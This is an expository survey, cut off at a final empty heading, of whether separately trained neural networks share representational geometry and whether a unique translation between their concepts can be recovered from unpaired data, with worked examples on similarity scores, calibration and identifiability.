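# Similar Representational Geometry and the Existence of a Unique Translation Between Concepts

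## Five different claims about two representations

In machine learning, a representation, or embedding, is the rule a model uses to assign a vector (a list of numbers) to each input or concept it handles. Two neural networks that learn separately often place the same concepts in nearly the same pattern of distances. This observation has prompted larger claims that one can translate between the two networks, that only one translation fits, that a computer can find it without a dictionary, and that a goal written in one network's terms would keep its meaning when translated. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one can fail to establish the next.

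### Why coordinates are private and distances are not

A language model might represent the word "cat" as a list of numbers that begins 0.1, −0.4, 0.5. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) give this example in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* and explain that training arranges the lists so that "cat" is near "kitten" and far from "truck". A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between two concepts.

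The individual entries in a representation mean nothing outside the model. A network starts from random numbers and is trained on data in random order, so which of the many arrangements that suit its task equally well it ends up with is largely an accident. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two image classifiers of comparable accuracy. One represents a Persian cat as 0.82, −0.34, 0.91 and so on, through 512 dimensions, and the other represents it as −0.47, 0.65, −0.23 and so on, through 2,048. Comparing 0.82 with −0.47 is meaningless. Similarly, two maps of a town can use different grids, so that the station has unrelated grid references but is 400 metres from the church on both.

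Distances within a model correspond to the 400 metres. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) observe that retraining a network from scratch changes the coordinates but roughly preserves the distances and angles. They trace this observation to a 2015 blog post by the researcher Chris Olah. Maiorca calls the coordinates and the direction of the axes extrinsic properties, and calls distances, angles and which points are near each other intrinsic properties.

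Here are five animals in two invented models with only two dimensions each.

| Animal | Model A | Model B | Distance from dog, in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (5, 5) | 0 |
| wolf | (1, 0) | (5, 6) | 1 |
| cat | (0, 2) | (3, 5) | 2 |
| horse | (−3, 0) | (5, 2) | 3 |
| jellyfish | (6, 8) | (−3, 11) | 10 |

Every animal has different coordinates in the two models, but all ten distances between animals are the same, including those not in the table (wolf to cat is √5, about 2.24, in both). Model B is model A after a quarter turn and a shift, so an animal at (x, y) in A is at (5 − y, 5 + x) in B. This formula is a translation, meaning a map from one representation to the other. It also gives the true correspondence, which matches dog to dog, wolf to wolf and so on. Many translations do not, such as the useless rule that sends every animal to the point (5, 5).

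Real models agree less closely. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out that two language models may well disagree on whether a dog is more like a cat or a wolf, while both represent a jellyfish as very different from a dog. In the article, the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes comparing models as "measuring the similarity of similarities". The hope is that similarity depends mostly on the things being compared. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) gives the example of two sentences, "I love your dog" and "I love my cat", whose similarity should, in theory, depend little on which model encodes them.

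A model can stretch one region of its space and squeeze another without losing information, but this changes the straight-line distances between points. For this reason, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that the comparison is sound only when both models assign the same distance to every pair of data points. They take that distance from the data, not from the model's coordinates. The toy example doesn't have this problem because a turn and a shift leave distances unchanged.

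### With pairs and without them

The first column of the table identifies which point in model B is the dog. A pair, or anchor, is an item known to be the same thing in both representations; the usual example is a photograph and its caption. Given enough pairs, a translation can be found by ordinary regression, which fits a map that takes the first member of each pair to the second. Even a few pairs help. Moschella and colleagues describe every item by its similarity to a set of anchors (they measure angles, but distances make the same point). Suppose the wolf and the jellyfish are known pairs. The cat can then be identified in either model, without using its coordinates, as the animal 2.24 from the wolf and 8.49 from the jellyfish.

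If we now hide the first column and shuffle the entries of model B, we are left with unpaired data, meaning two sets of unlabeled vectors. According to Syrota and colleagues, a method can then use only the distances between points within each set and how densely the points are packed in different regions.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, compare pairs to the stone that carried one text in Greek and Egyptian, which let Champollion and Young read the Egyptian. Unpaired alignment is decipherment without the stone. It can be even harder than the shuffled table suggests, because the two sets may hold different items, in different numbers, with vectors of different lengths. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, distinguish two tasks. In matching, each vector's partner is always or nearly always in the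 other set, and the method must pick it out. In translation, as they define it, the partner is absent, and the method must produce the vector that the other model would have given. A rule that can translate can also do any matching, by picking the candidate nearest to the vector it produces. But a matching doesn't provide a translation rule, since a list of five matched animals doesn't give the position of a sixth.

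### The Platonic hypothesis and its stronger version

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed an explanation for why separate networks should form similar representations. In their account, photographs and sentences are projections of the same world, and networks that learn from either are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They converge further as models grow and as data and tasks become more varied. The name comes from Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. The hypothesis rests on three proposed pressures. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few; a larger network is more likely to be able to learn the best representation; and deep networks tend to learn simple fits, with a stronger tendency in larger networks.

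The paper also gives an idealised case in which convergence follows by argument. Suppose the world is a sequence of discrete events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, so that either one identifies the event. Then two pictures turn up near each other in time exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur together from observations drawn at random. Under mild conditions the best such network f satisfies

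⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + constant,

where the left side is the inner product of two vectors (a measure of how far they point the same way) and the right side records how much more often a occurs near b than it does in general. The right side is the same for pictures and for sentences, so the table of inner products, which the paper calls the kernel, must be the same as well. Vectors can all turn together without changing any inner product, which is why the argument delivers a shared kernel and not shared coordinates.

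Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails in the real world. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they expect two representations to agree only to the extent that their inputs carry the same information. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley researcher who has advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that people visit art museums for something the catalogue leaves out.

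Researchers also disagree about how much metaphysics the hypothesis involves. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, on which models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, from a stronger one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. Ramidi and Scharp accept the shared geometry but reject the Platonic conclusion, partly because all the data come from human life on Earth. This disagreement matters less than it may seem to for translating between two models trained on human data, because they would still share a geometry even if both inherited it from human habits.

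The original 2024 hypothesis concerns agreement between items whose partners are already known. Huh and colleagues needed captioned pictures to compare a vision model with a language model. They mention, as a possible consequence, that convergence could help people find mappings "even without paired data". Jha and colleagues made that possibility the claim itself and called it the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks with the same objective and modality (kind of input, such as text) but different data and architectures converge to a universal space, such that a method can learn a translation between them "without any pairwise correspondence". This claim is stronger than the original but narrower in scope, since the original spans different objectives and modalities. Schnaus and colleagues have since extended the strong version across modalities, from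 images to text.

The terms "strong" and "weak" do not yet have settled meanings. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) uses them for a different contrast, between item-by-item agreement and agreement between whole distributions. Readers should therefore check what "the strong hypothesis" means when it appears in a recent paper.

### Why a goal needs a translation

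The link to values predates all of this work. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that scores how good each state of its world model is. Say the agent learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Then it adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. The old utility function is not defined on the states of the new model. If U is the old utility function and φ maps each new state to an old one, then U∘φ (apply φ, then U) is a utility function the agent can use in the new model.

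Whether the agent pursues the intended goal then depends on φ. If φ confuses dogs with wolves, an agent told to protect dogs will competently protect wolves. De Blanc asked that φ depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how their states are labelled, which is the unpaired problem. So if independent world models do share a geometry, one might hope to derive φ from that geometry, without a human going through the new model concept by concept.

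### The five claims

Similarity alone does not justify that hope. The five claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest, each with a case in which it holds but the next one fails.

1. The two representations are similar: for items whose pairing is already known, the distances in one roughly agree with the distances in the other. Move model B's wolf from 1 to 1.1 units from the dog, and the models are still very similar, but no matching of the five animals preserves every distance.
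2. A structure-preserving translation exists: some one-to-one map, an isomorphism, keeps every distance and also how often each item occurs. Keep only the dog and the wolf, equally common, and swapping them preserves the structure as well as the true correspondence does.
3. The translation is unique: the true correspondence preserves the structure and no other map does, in which case Syrota and colleagues call it identifiable. Ten thousand items may admit exactly one such matching while every available search gets stuck on a wrong one.
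4. The translation is recoverable: a practical method finds the true correspondence from finite, unpaired data, up to some small error. A method may place every mushroom very close to its true partner while the goal gives opposite values to an edible species and the deadly one right beside it.
5. The translation is accurate enough for values: a utility function carried across it still ranks outcomes as it should.

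A claim on this list can hold even when an earlier one fails. Suppose model B had mixed up dog and jellyfish in training, placing dog at (−3, 11) and jellyfish at (5, 5). The two sets of points would have exactly the same shape as before, and exactly one map would preserve all the distances. But that map would send dog to jellyfish, so the translation would be wrong despite preserving the structure perfectly, and similarity on the known pairs would be poor. This is why uniqueness, as stated above, requires the true correspondence to preserve the structure. The last claim can also hold without the third, because swapping dogs and wolves does not affect a goal that values them equally.

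A unique translation can be hard to recover, partly because there are so many possible matchings. Five animals allow 120, which a person could check in an afternoon, but twenty allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Practical methods therefore improve a guess step by step, and Syrota and colleagues note that in the standard version of the problem, such methods can settle on an answer that is not the best one. More computing or a better starting guess may fix that. Neither helps when several translations preserve the structure equally well, and *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) argues that collecting more items with the same symmetry does not help either. Choosing between those translations requires information from outside the two geometries. A single known pair is sometimes enough. For example, if the only ambiguity is which of two animals is the dog and which is the wolf, identifying the dog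 also identifies the wolf.

The 2024 hypothesis is a claim about similarity. The strong version is that a method can learn a translation from unpaired data, at least between models of the same kind. It refers only to "a translation", and leaves open whether another would fit equally well and how much error would be acceptable for a given goal.

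## What similarity scores measure and what they have shown

Most published evidence that models converge shows only that they are similar. Researchers feed the same items to two models, reduce the comparison to a single score, and check whether the score rises as models improve. There are many of these scores, and they measure different things. By late 2026, several groups had used them to draw conflicting conclusions about largely the same models.

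### Three scores

A comparison of two models starts with n items, such as 1,024 photographs with captions. Model X gives each photograph a vector, and model Y gives each caption a vector. Row i of both lists of vectors belongs to the same item.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, starts from all n(n − 1)/2 distances between items in X and the corresponding distances in Y. It replaces each distance by its rank (shortest, second shortest and so on) and correlates the two sets of ranks:

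RSA(X, Y) = corr( rank of D_X(i, j), rank of D_Y(i, j) ), over all i < j.

Only the order of the distances matters. Turning, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging either space leaves the score unchanged, and so does any distortion that keeps the longer of two distances longer. (Many studies use the angle between vectors instead of the straight-line distance. A shift then does change the score.)

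Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares inner products. Subtract the average vector of each model from all its vectors, and let K_X(i, j) be the inner product of items i and j in X, and K_Y(i, j) the same in Y. Then

CKA(X, Y) = Σ K_X(i, j) K_Y(i, j) / √( Σ K_X(i, j)² × Σ K_Y(i, j)² ),

where each sum runs over all i and j. The result lies between 0 and 1. Turns, reflections, shifts and uniform enlargement again leave it unchanged. But stretching long distances more than short ones can lower CKA even if the order of the distances survives.

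Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap needs less agreement. If N_X(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in X, and N_Y(i) the same in Y, then

overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

A score of 0.3 with k = 10 means that on average three of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Changing the distances between items does not affect the score as long as each item keeps the same nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues relied on this score, with k = 10, after finding only a weak trend with CKA.

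A similarity score that no invertible linear map can change is sometimes uninformative, even though ordinary regression can undo such a map. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) repeats the explanation from the 2019 work by Kornblith and colleagues that introduced CKA. When vectors have at least as many entries as there are items, and the items' vectors are linearly independent, some invertible linear map carries any such set of vectors onto any other, so the score gives the same result for all of them. On this view, the 2024 hypothesis has no definite truth value until its defenders specify what they are comparing and which changes they will disregard. The choice of inputs matters too, because two models can agree on one collection of items and differ on another.

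### Every score needs the pairing

In all three formulas, i refers to the same item in X and in Y, so someone has to pair the items before computing a score. Unpaired translation requires finding that pairing without being given it, so a high score cannot show that such a translation is possible.

The five animals from the previous section show how RSA depends on which points are paired. If dog and jellyfish swap positions in model B, six of the ten distances change and the RSA score is −0.33. The two sets of points still fit exactly over each other, but the score is lower than that of two unrelated models.

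With more items, swapping two of them changes only a small fraction of the distances. Suppose two models arrange 1,000 concepts identically, and we swap concepts i and j in one model. Each has a distance to the 998 other concepts, so 2 × 998 = 1,996 distances change. The distance between i and j stays the same, and so do all the distances that involve neither. There are 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 distances in total, so the swap changes about 0.4% of them.

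The effect on the correlation follows from a short calculation. The swap only moves distances to different places in the list, so both lists have the same mean and the same variance σ². For two such lists, the correlation is

r = 1 − (average squared difference) / 2σ².

Unaltered distances contribute nothing to the average. An altered one contributes (d(i, m) − d(j, m))², where m is some third concept. If i and j are unrelated, so that the distance from m to i gives no clue to the distance from m to j, the two distances behave like independent draws with variance σ², and their squared difference averages 2σ². Therefore

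r ≈ 1 − (1,996/499,500) × (2σ²/2σ²) ≈ 0.996.

RSA gives the same figure, because the swap moves the ranks around in the same way. Now suppose i and j are close neighbours, a distance δ apart. By the triangle inequality, no third concept can be more than δ further from one than from the other, so

r ≥ 1 − 0.004 × δ²/2σ².

If δ is half of σ, the correlation is at least 0.9995. Confusing dogs with wolves, which would ruin a plan to protect dogs, is therefore harder to detect from the score than confusing dogs with jellyfish.

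Neighbour overlap is no more sensitive. Swapping two unrelated concepts i and j makes both of their neighbour lists wrong, which spoils 2k entries. Each concept also appears in about k other lists, which spoils another 2k. The total is 4k entries out of 1,000k, or 0.4% again. For n concepts, either score falls by about 4/n. In this noiseless case, the true correspondence still scores 1 and the swap 0.996, so a search that could try every matching would find the difference. But real models score far below 1, and an average over the whole set doesn't show which concepts lower the score.

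### What unrelated models score

Low scores are also hard to interpret, because unrelated models do not generally score zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) works out the scores that chance alone produces.

If models X and Y are unrelated, an item's k neighbours in Y are a random choice from the n − 1 other items. Each has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in X, so the expected neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and 1,024 items, this is just under 0.01, whatever the size of the models.

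CKA is different, because its chance level grows with width, the number of entries in each vector. Its numerator amounts to adding up the squared covariance between every coordinate of X and every coordinate of Y. In a finite sample, unrelated coordinates still show small accidental covariances. If every coordinate has unit variance, each squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1), and a pair of models with widths d_X and d_Y has d_X × d_Y of them. After normalisation, chance CKA grows roughly like width divided by sample size. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over random pairings:

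chance CKA = √(p_X p_Y) / (n − 1),

where p is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which a model's vectors spread. Two unrelated models with 300 effective dimensions each would score 0.29 on 1,024 items. Gröger and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed sample and a simple model of partly shared signals, CKA tends to 1 as width grows, however weak the real similarity. They found no such drift in RSA, whose chance level stayed near zero.

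Depth also biases scores upward. A network has many layers, each with its own representation, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 form 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is above their average. Bigger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both biases make scores rise with model size, which the convergence hypothesis also predicts.

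The remedy of Gröger and colleagues, which they call calibration, is to destroy the pairing on purpose. They shuffle the rows of one model, applying the same shuffle to every layer, and recompute the reported statistic, including the search for the best pair of layers. After several hundred shuffles they have a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(raw score − τ) / (1 − τ),

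or zero if the raw score is below τ. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.29, while a perfect score stays at 1.

They then repeated the comparison of Huh and colleagues on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA with a built-in bias correction, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For neighbour overlap, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Calibration therefore removed most of the evidence that global similarity increases as language models get better, but some global similarity remained, since both kinds of score were still above chance in all 204 pairs.

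Gröger and colleagues also tried a variant of CKA that counts only very close items and takes their exact distances into account. For most pairs of models, the scores were indistinguishable from chance. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on how near those neighbours are, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer a reason why this could happen. In their statistical model, each object has a short list of attributes that is the same for every network, but each network has its own direction for every attribute and its own weight for the attribute in each object. Objects that share many attributes end up close together in any good network. How close depends on each network's own weights and directions, so the larger geometry can differ.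 The statistical model also includes noise from limited training data, and consistent with this, they found that common English words align better across models than rare ones. An average score can therefore be fairly high even when rarer concepts align much less well, which matters for translation. They also suspect that part of the rise of CKA with width is genuine, because a wider network has room to keep its attribute directions closer to perpendicular.

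### The dispute over what converges

The Aristotelian reading met objections from two sides. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the sceptic Alexei Efros, says that it concedes too much. The paper argues that with only 1,024 images to choose from, two models may agree on a photograph's nearest neighbour merely because nothing closer is available. Among a million photographs, the vision model might reasonably pick a car in the same pose, while the language model might just as reasonably pick a caption about the same make of car.

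With k = 10, overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.135 on 1,024 items and 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 after the same enlargement, so agreement was still possible on the larger set. Overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the items as the set grew, which is about the same proportion as ten neighbours out of 1,024. They interpret the "local" agreement that survives calibration as agreement about broad categories.

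A second experiment, on the standard ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, supports this. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which representations vary most, and the two kinds of model share those directions. More detailed captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words.

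*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared neighbour overlap with CKA. Overlap is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores the values. It connects all the items in each model by the set of links with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links the two models' trees share. This score also rises with capability after calibration. The paper then gives less credit to shared links and shared neighbours whose distances differ between the models. The stricter this requirement, the weaker the agreement and the flatter its trend, both locally and globally. The paper concludes that relations converge at every scale,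 while distances converge much less.

Shi and colleagues try to resolve this by ordering the criteria by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of representations that meets the first also meets the second. When no two distances within a model are equal, the main chain, from weakest to strongest, is as follows.

| What must agree exactly | Score that equals 1 in that case |
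|---|---|
| Each item's k nearest neighbours | Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap |
| Each item's ranking of all the others by distance | |
| The order of all distances | RSA |
| All distances, up to one overall scale factor | Linear CKA |
| All distances | |

Spanning trees are on a side branch because the order of all distances determines the tree, but two representations can have identical neighbour sets and different trees, or identical trees and different neighbour sets. Huh and colleagues' idealised argument predicts agreement in the bottom row, while their evidence comes from the top row. A translation that preserves every distance also requires agreement in the bottom row.

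Part of the disagreement seems to come from using different criteria. If k stays fixed while the set grows, the k nearest neighbours make up a smaller share of the set, so a high score requires finer agreement. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, Shi and colleagues saw the median overlap between vision and language models fall from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between copies of one small language model trained from different random starts hardly changed. When k was a fixed percentage of the set, scores stayed nearly stable. They argue that this at least partly explains the collapse that Koepke and colleagues reported. Fine-grained agreement between vision and language is still weak in both sets of measurements.

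The spanning-tree result is weakened more, because every such tree must contain the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links the two models' trees share. The global score therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links agree more often than they would by chance, but no trend with model size has been established.

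Shi and colleagues also argue that calibration can reverse a trend if the threshold rises faster than the raw score as models grow. For a best-layer CKA score, the threshold depends on the layer with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layer with the real agreement. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When the layer was fixed in advance and the vectors were prepared as in the 2024 work, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families tested. Shi and colleagues therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

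The question does seem open, because the trends are fragile in both directions. The LLaMA-1 correlation used only three models, too few to rule out chance. In the BLOOMZ family, at middle layers, the size trends of CKA and overlap were 0.70 and 0.84 when the researchers clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to unit length, but −1.00 and −0.92 without clipping. So even the rise in neighbour overlap, which most parties to the dispute accept, can depend on a preprocessing step. The results for bias-corrected CKA are also hard to reconcile. Calibration removed its trend in Gröger and colleagues' study but changed it by at most 0.06 in Shi and colleagues' study. Gröger and colleagues pooled three families of language models, while Shi and colleagues measured each family separately, which may explain some of the difference.

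In a test more directly relevant to translation, Shi and colleagues examined whether 136 pairs of vision and language models put distances in the same order and differed only in scale. If they did, a single stretching rule could convert one model's distances into the other's. In the median pair, such a rule explained about 0.1% or less of the mismatch beyond what a simple linear adjustment explained. The models therefore disagree about which things are closer to which.

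*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) defends the original hypothesis with a theorem about networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of an input from another view. If images and text depict the same world, and the pairs of views used in training relate the same states of that world in both, then the two training problems are the same problem in different coordinates. Their solutions therefore match up to a rotation, which preserves every distance. The paper also reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained along these lines, aligned better than language models with 70 billion. So the weak agreement of existing language models may partly reflect how they learn rather than a limit on what text and images have in common. However, the theorem's premise is hard to meet, since an image of a car and a caption naming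 its make, for example, do not pick out the same state of the world.

### How large the agreement is

Most of this argument is about trends, but a translation depends on the level of agreement between two particular models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compare these levels in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, using 1,024 items and k = 10 throughout.

On Wikipedia images, whose captions are short and noisy, the best-matching pair of layers from a recent vision model and a recent language model had an overlap of 0.143. This means they shared about 1.4 of ten nearest neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. On two collections with cleaner captions written by people, overlap rose above 0.3. That is higher than the overlap for CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained on matched images and text, but lower than for a newer system of that kind. Two models of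 the same modality reached about 0.5, so about half of an item's ten nearest neighbours typically differed even between them.

Better captions also strengthened the link between language models' general knowledge and their alignment with vision. Koepke and colleagues had tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia images and found that recent ones no longer align better with vision as their reasoning scores improve. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models and found a correlation of 0.66 between general knowledge and alignment on the detailed captions, against 0.46 on the Wikipedia ones. The correlation was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were cut to a tenth of their length, so their accuracy seems to matter more than their length. Skill at mathematics word problems showed no significant correlation with alignment. With only 1,024 items, these results still show agreement only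 at the coarse scale that Koepke and colleagues describe.

The agreement also occupies a small part of each representation. Herbst and colleagues kept only the directions along which the vectors vary most and recomputed the overlap. About 100 dimensions preserved most of it, although the language models use between 1,536 and 5,120. Herbst and colleagues suggest that the discarded directions hold mainly noise or information specific to one modality. Koepke and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet and found that each model ordered items consistently along the directions with less variation, so these were not noise, but that models of the other modality did not match that order.

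## When exactly one translation preserves the structure

The scores in the previous section show that real models agree on distances only loosely. Even if two models agreed on every distance, several translations between their concepts might preserve those distances, and we could not use the distances to determine which one was right. The number of these translations depends on the symmetries of the arrangement.

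### Counting the translations

An isometry from model X to model Y is a translation A that preserves every distance, so A(x) and A(y) are as far apart in Y as x and y are in X. An isomorphism, as before, is an isometry that also matches the items of X and Y one to one and preserves how often they occur. A symmetry is an isomorphism from a representation onto itself. Every representation has at least one symmetry, the identity, which leaves every item in place.

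One isomorphism A from X to Y and the symmetries of X together determine all the other isomorphisms. If S is a symmetry of X, applying S and then A preserves every distance and frequency, so A∘S is also an isomorphism.

Every isomorphism from X to Y has the form A∘S, where S is a symmetry of X. To see this, let T be any isomorphism from X to Y. Applying T and then the inverse of A takes X to Y and back without changing any distance or frequency, so the combined map is a symmetry S of X, and T = A∘S. Different symmetries give different translations because A never maps two concepts to the same one. The number of perfect translations therefore equals the number of symmetries of X. If the identity is the only symmetry, A is the only isomorphism, and the true correspondence is identifiable as long as it is an isomorphism.

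### Four concepts at the corners of a rectangle

Suppose both models place four equally common concepts at the corners of a 3-by-4 rectangle, at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 3). Of the 24 ways to match one model's concepts to the other's, four preserve every distance: the true correspondence, the left-right reflection, the top-bottom reflection and the half turn. RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap would each equal 1 under any of these four matchings.

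With a fifth concept at (1, 0), on a long side and one unit from a corner, only the true matching out of 120 possible ones preserves the distances. Only one pair of concepts is at distance 1, so any symmetry must map that pair to itself. It cannot swap the two, because the corner has another concept 5 units away and the new concept does not. The new concept is therefore fixed. Its distances to the four corners are 1, 3, 3.16 and 4.24, all different, so every corner is fixed too.

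The number of translations left depends on where the fifth concept is. At the centre of the rectangle it would leave all four, and at the midpoint of a long side it would leave two. Frequencies can also rule out translations. If one corner concept occurs twice as often as each of the other three, the four corners have only one translation even without a fifth concept, because every symmetry except the identity moves every corner.

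### Where a shared distance could come from

The rectangle example assumes that both models assign the same distances. Syrota and colleagues derive this from assumptions about the data. They treat the data as a smooth surface inside the space of all possible observations. Images of handwritten digits, for example, fill only a thin sheet in the space of all pixel arrangements. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. The surface must be connected and finite in extent, and the data must reach all of it. Each model must also give different data points different representations and keep neighbouring points together. A model is then like a map of the surface, and translating between two models means switching from one map to the other.

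The pullback distance between two points in a model's space is the length of the shortest path between them, measured by decoding each point on the path into an image and adding up how much the image changes. One model may stretch a region that the other squeezes, but corresponding paths in the two models pass through the same images, so their lengths agree. Under these assumptions, the true correspondence is always an isomorphism, whatever the architecture or training method. By the counting argument, this correspondence is identifiable if and only if the data have no symmetry except the identity. This condition depends only on the data, so training better models cannot make an ambiguous translation unique.

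Syrota and colleagues tested the shared distance on variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct the image from it. They trained the two models in each pair on the same images but with different priors, which are assumptions about how the vectors should be distributed. One prior was a single bell-shaped distribution, and the other was a more flexible mixture. The table compares how closely the two models in a pair agreed about the same images.

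| Images | Distance | Correlation between models | Images with the same nearest neighbour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pullback | 0.976–0.983 | 84–86% |
| Handwritten digits | Straight-line | 0.71 | 43–44% |
| Clothing | Pullback | 0.973–0.976 | 79–81% |
| Clothing | Straight-line | 0.61 | 31–33% |

The straight-line distances also differed in scale, by a factor of about three for digits and five for clothing, so no turn and shift could relate the models well. Even the best rigid map fitted on known pairs ranked the right image first for only 51% of digits and 7% of clothing images. A flexible map fitted on known pairs did so for more than 99% of both.

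This is good evidence for the premise when two models decode into the same kind of data, because changes in pixels then give them a common measure of distance. An image model and a language model have no such measure. The tests cover only models of the same kind of data, which Syrota and colleagues regard as the case to settle first. Their assumptions also exclude a model that discards information, such as a classifier that gives every Persian cat the same vector. So it would be premature to blame the weak agreement between vision and language models on the use of the wrong distance.

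### Bumps on a sphere

Syrota and colleagues illustrate the condition with data on the surface of an ordinary sphere. If the data cover it evenly, every rotation and reflection is a symmetry, so there are infinitely many perfect translations. If the data instead concentrate around one point, a symmetry has to keep that point in place, which leaves only rotations about the axis through it and reflections in planes that contain the axis. A second, smaller concentration away from the axis rules out the rotations and leaves one reflection, in the plane that contains the axis and the second concentration. A third concentration off that plane rules out the reflection as well, so only one translation remains.

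The next experiment tested whether the method could recover a known rotation. One model represented each point unchanged, and the other rotated every point by 60 degrees about a fixed axis. Each model received its own random sample of 2,000 points. With three bumps, the method recovered the rotation to within 5 degrees, even when the bumps had equal weights and widths and only the unequal distances between them broke the symmetry. With an even spread or a single bump, the error stayed large however many points the method used.

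Exact symmetry is the exception because it requires the density of the data at every point to equal the density at that point's image. Adding a tiny bump at one point, with no matching bump at its image, breaks the symmetry. If the data has no symmetry, a sufficiently small change cannot create one. Syrota and colleagues prove both statements for any data surface that meets their assumptions, so the absence of symmetry is generic in the mathematical sense.

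That sense is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't give the probability that real data is asymmetric or account for how large the asymmetry is. A tiny asymmetry makes the translation unique, but the second-best translation then fits almost as well, as happens with photographs of faces and their mirror images.

### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

Gromov-Wasserstein matching turns the search for an isomorphism into a minimisation problem. Given n items in each model and a matching m, its cost is

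cost(m) = (1/n²) Σ ( d_X(i, j) − d_Y(m(i), m(j)) )²,

where the sum runs over all i and j. The formula uses only distances within each model, so it needs neither labels nor shared coordinates. For the five concepts above, the true correspondence costs 0. Reflecting the corners left to right, with the fifth concept still matched to itself, costs 0.83. Swapping the fifth concept with the corner beside it costs only 0.26, so confusing two neighbours is a cheaper mistake here than reflecting the whole figure.

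The general version can split an item among several partners, which lets it compare sets of different sizes and continuous distributions. But a zero-cost matching cannot split items. If one item had two partners, the distance between those partners would have to equal the item's distance from itself, which is zero, so they would be the same point. A zero-cost matching is therefore one-to-one and preserves distances, and the method also requires it to preserve frequencies. Syrota and colleagues conclude that the optimal matchings are exactly the isomorphisms. When the data have no symmetry except the identity, the only optimal matching is the true correspondence.

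A step-by-step search may still get stuck before it reaches that optimum. A coarser method avoids this by matching items according to their lists of distances to all the other items. This reduces to a linear program, which a computer can solve to its true minimum. In the five-concept example the lists are all different, so they are enough to determine the translation. In the bare rectangle every corner has the list 3, 4, 5, so the lists cannot tell the corners apart. Items can share a list even when the data has no symmetry other than the identity. Syrota and colleagues construct such data on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, where almost every point shares its list with another.

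They therefore start from the distance lists and gradually shift to the full Gromov-Wasserstein cost. On the sphere with three bumps, when the full cost was used alone, between 4 and 8 of 10 runs ended more than 90 degrees from the true rotation, for every number of selected points up to 256. The combined method had no such failures with eight or more points. There is no proof that it always reaches the right answer.

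### Shuffled items and separate samples

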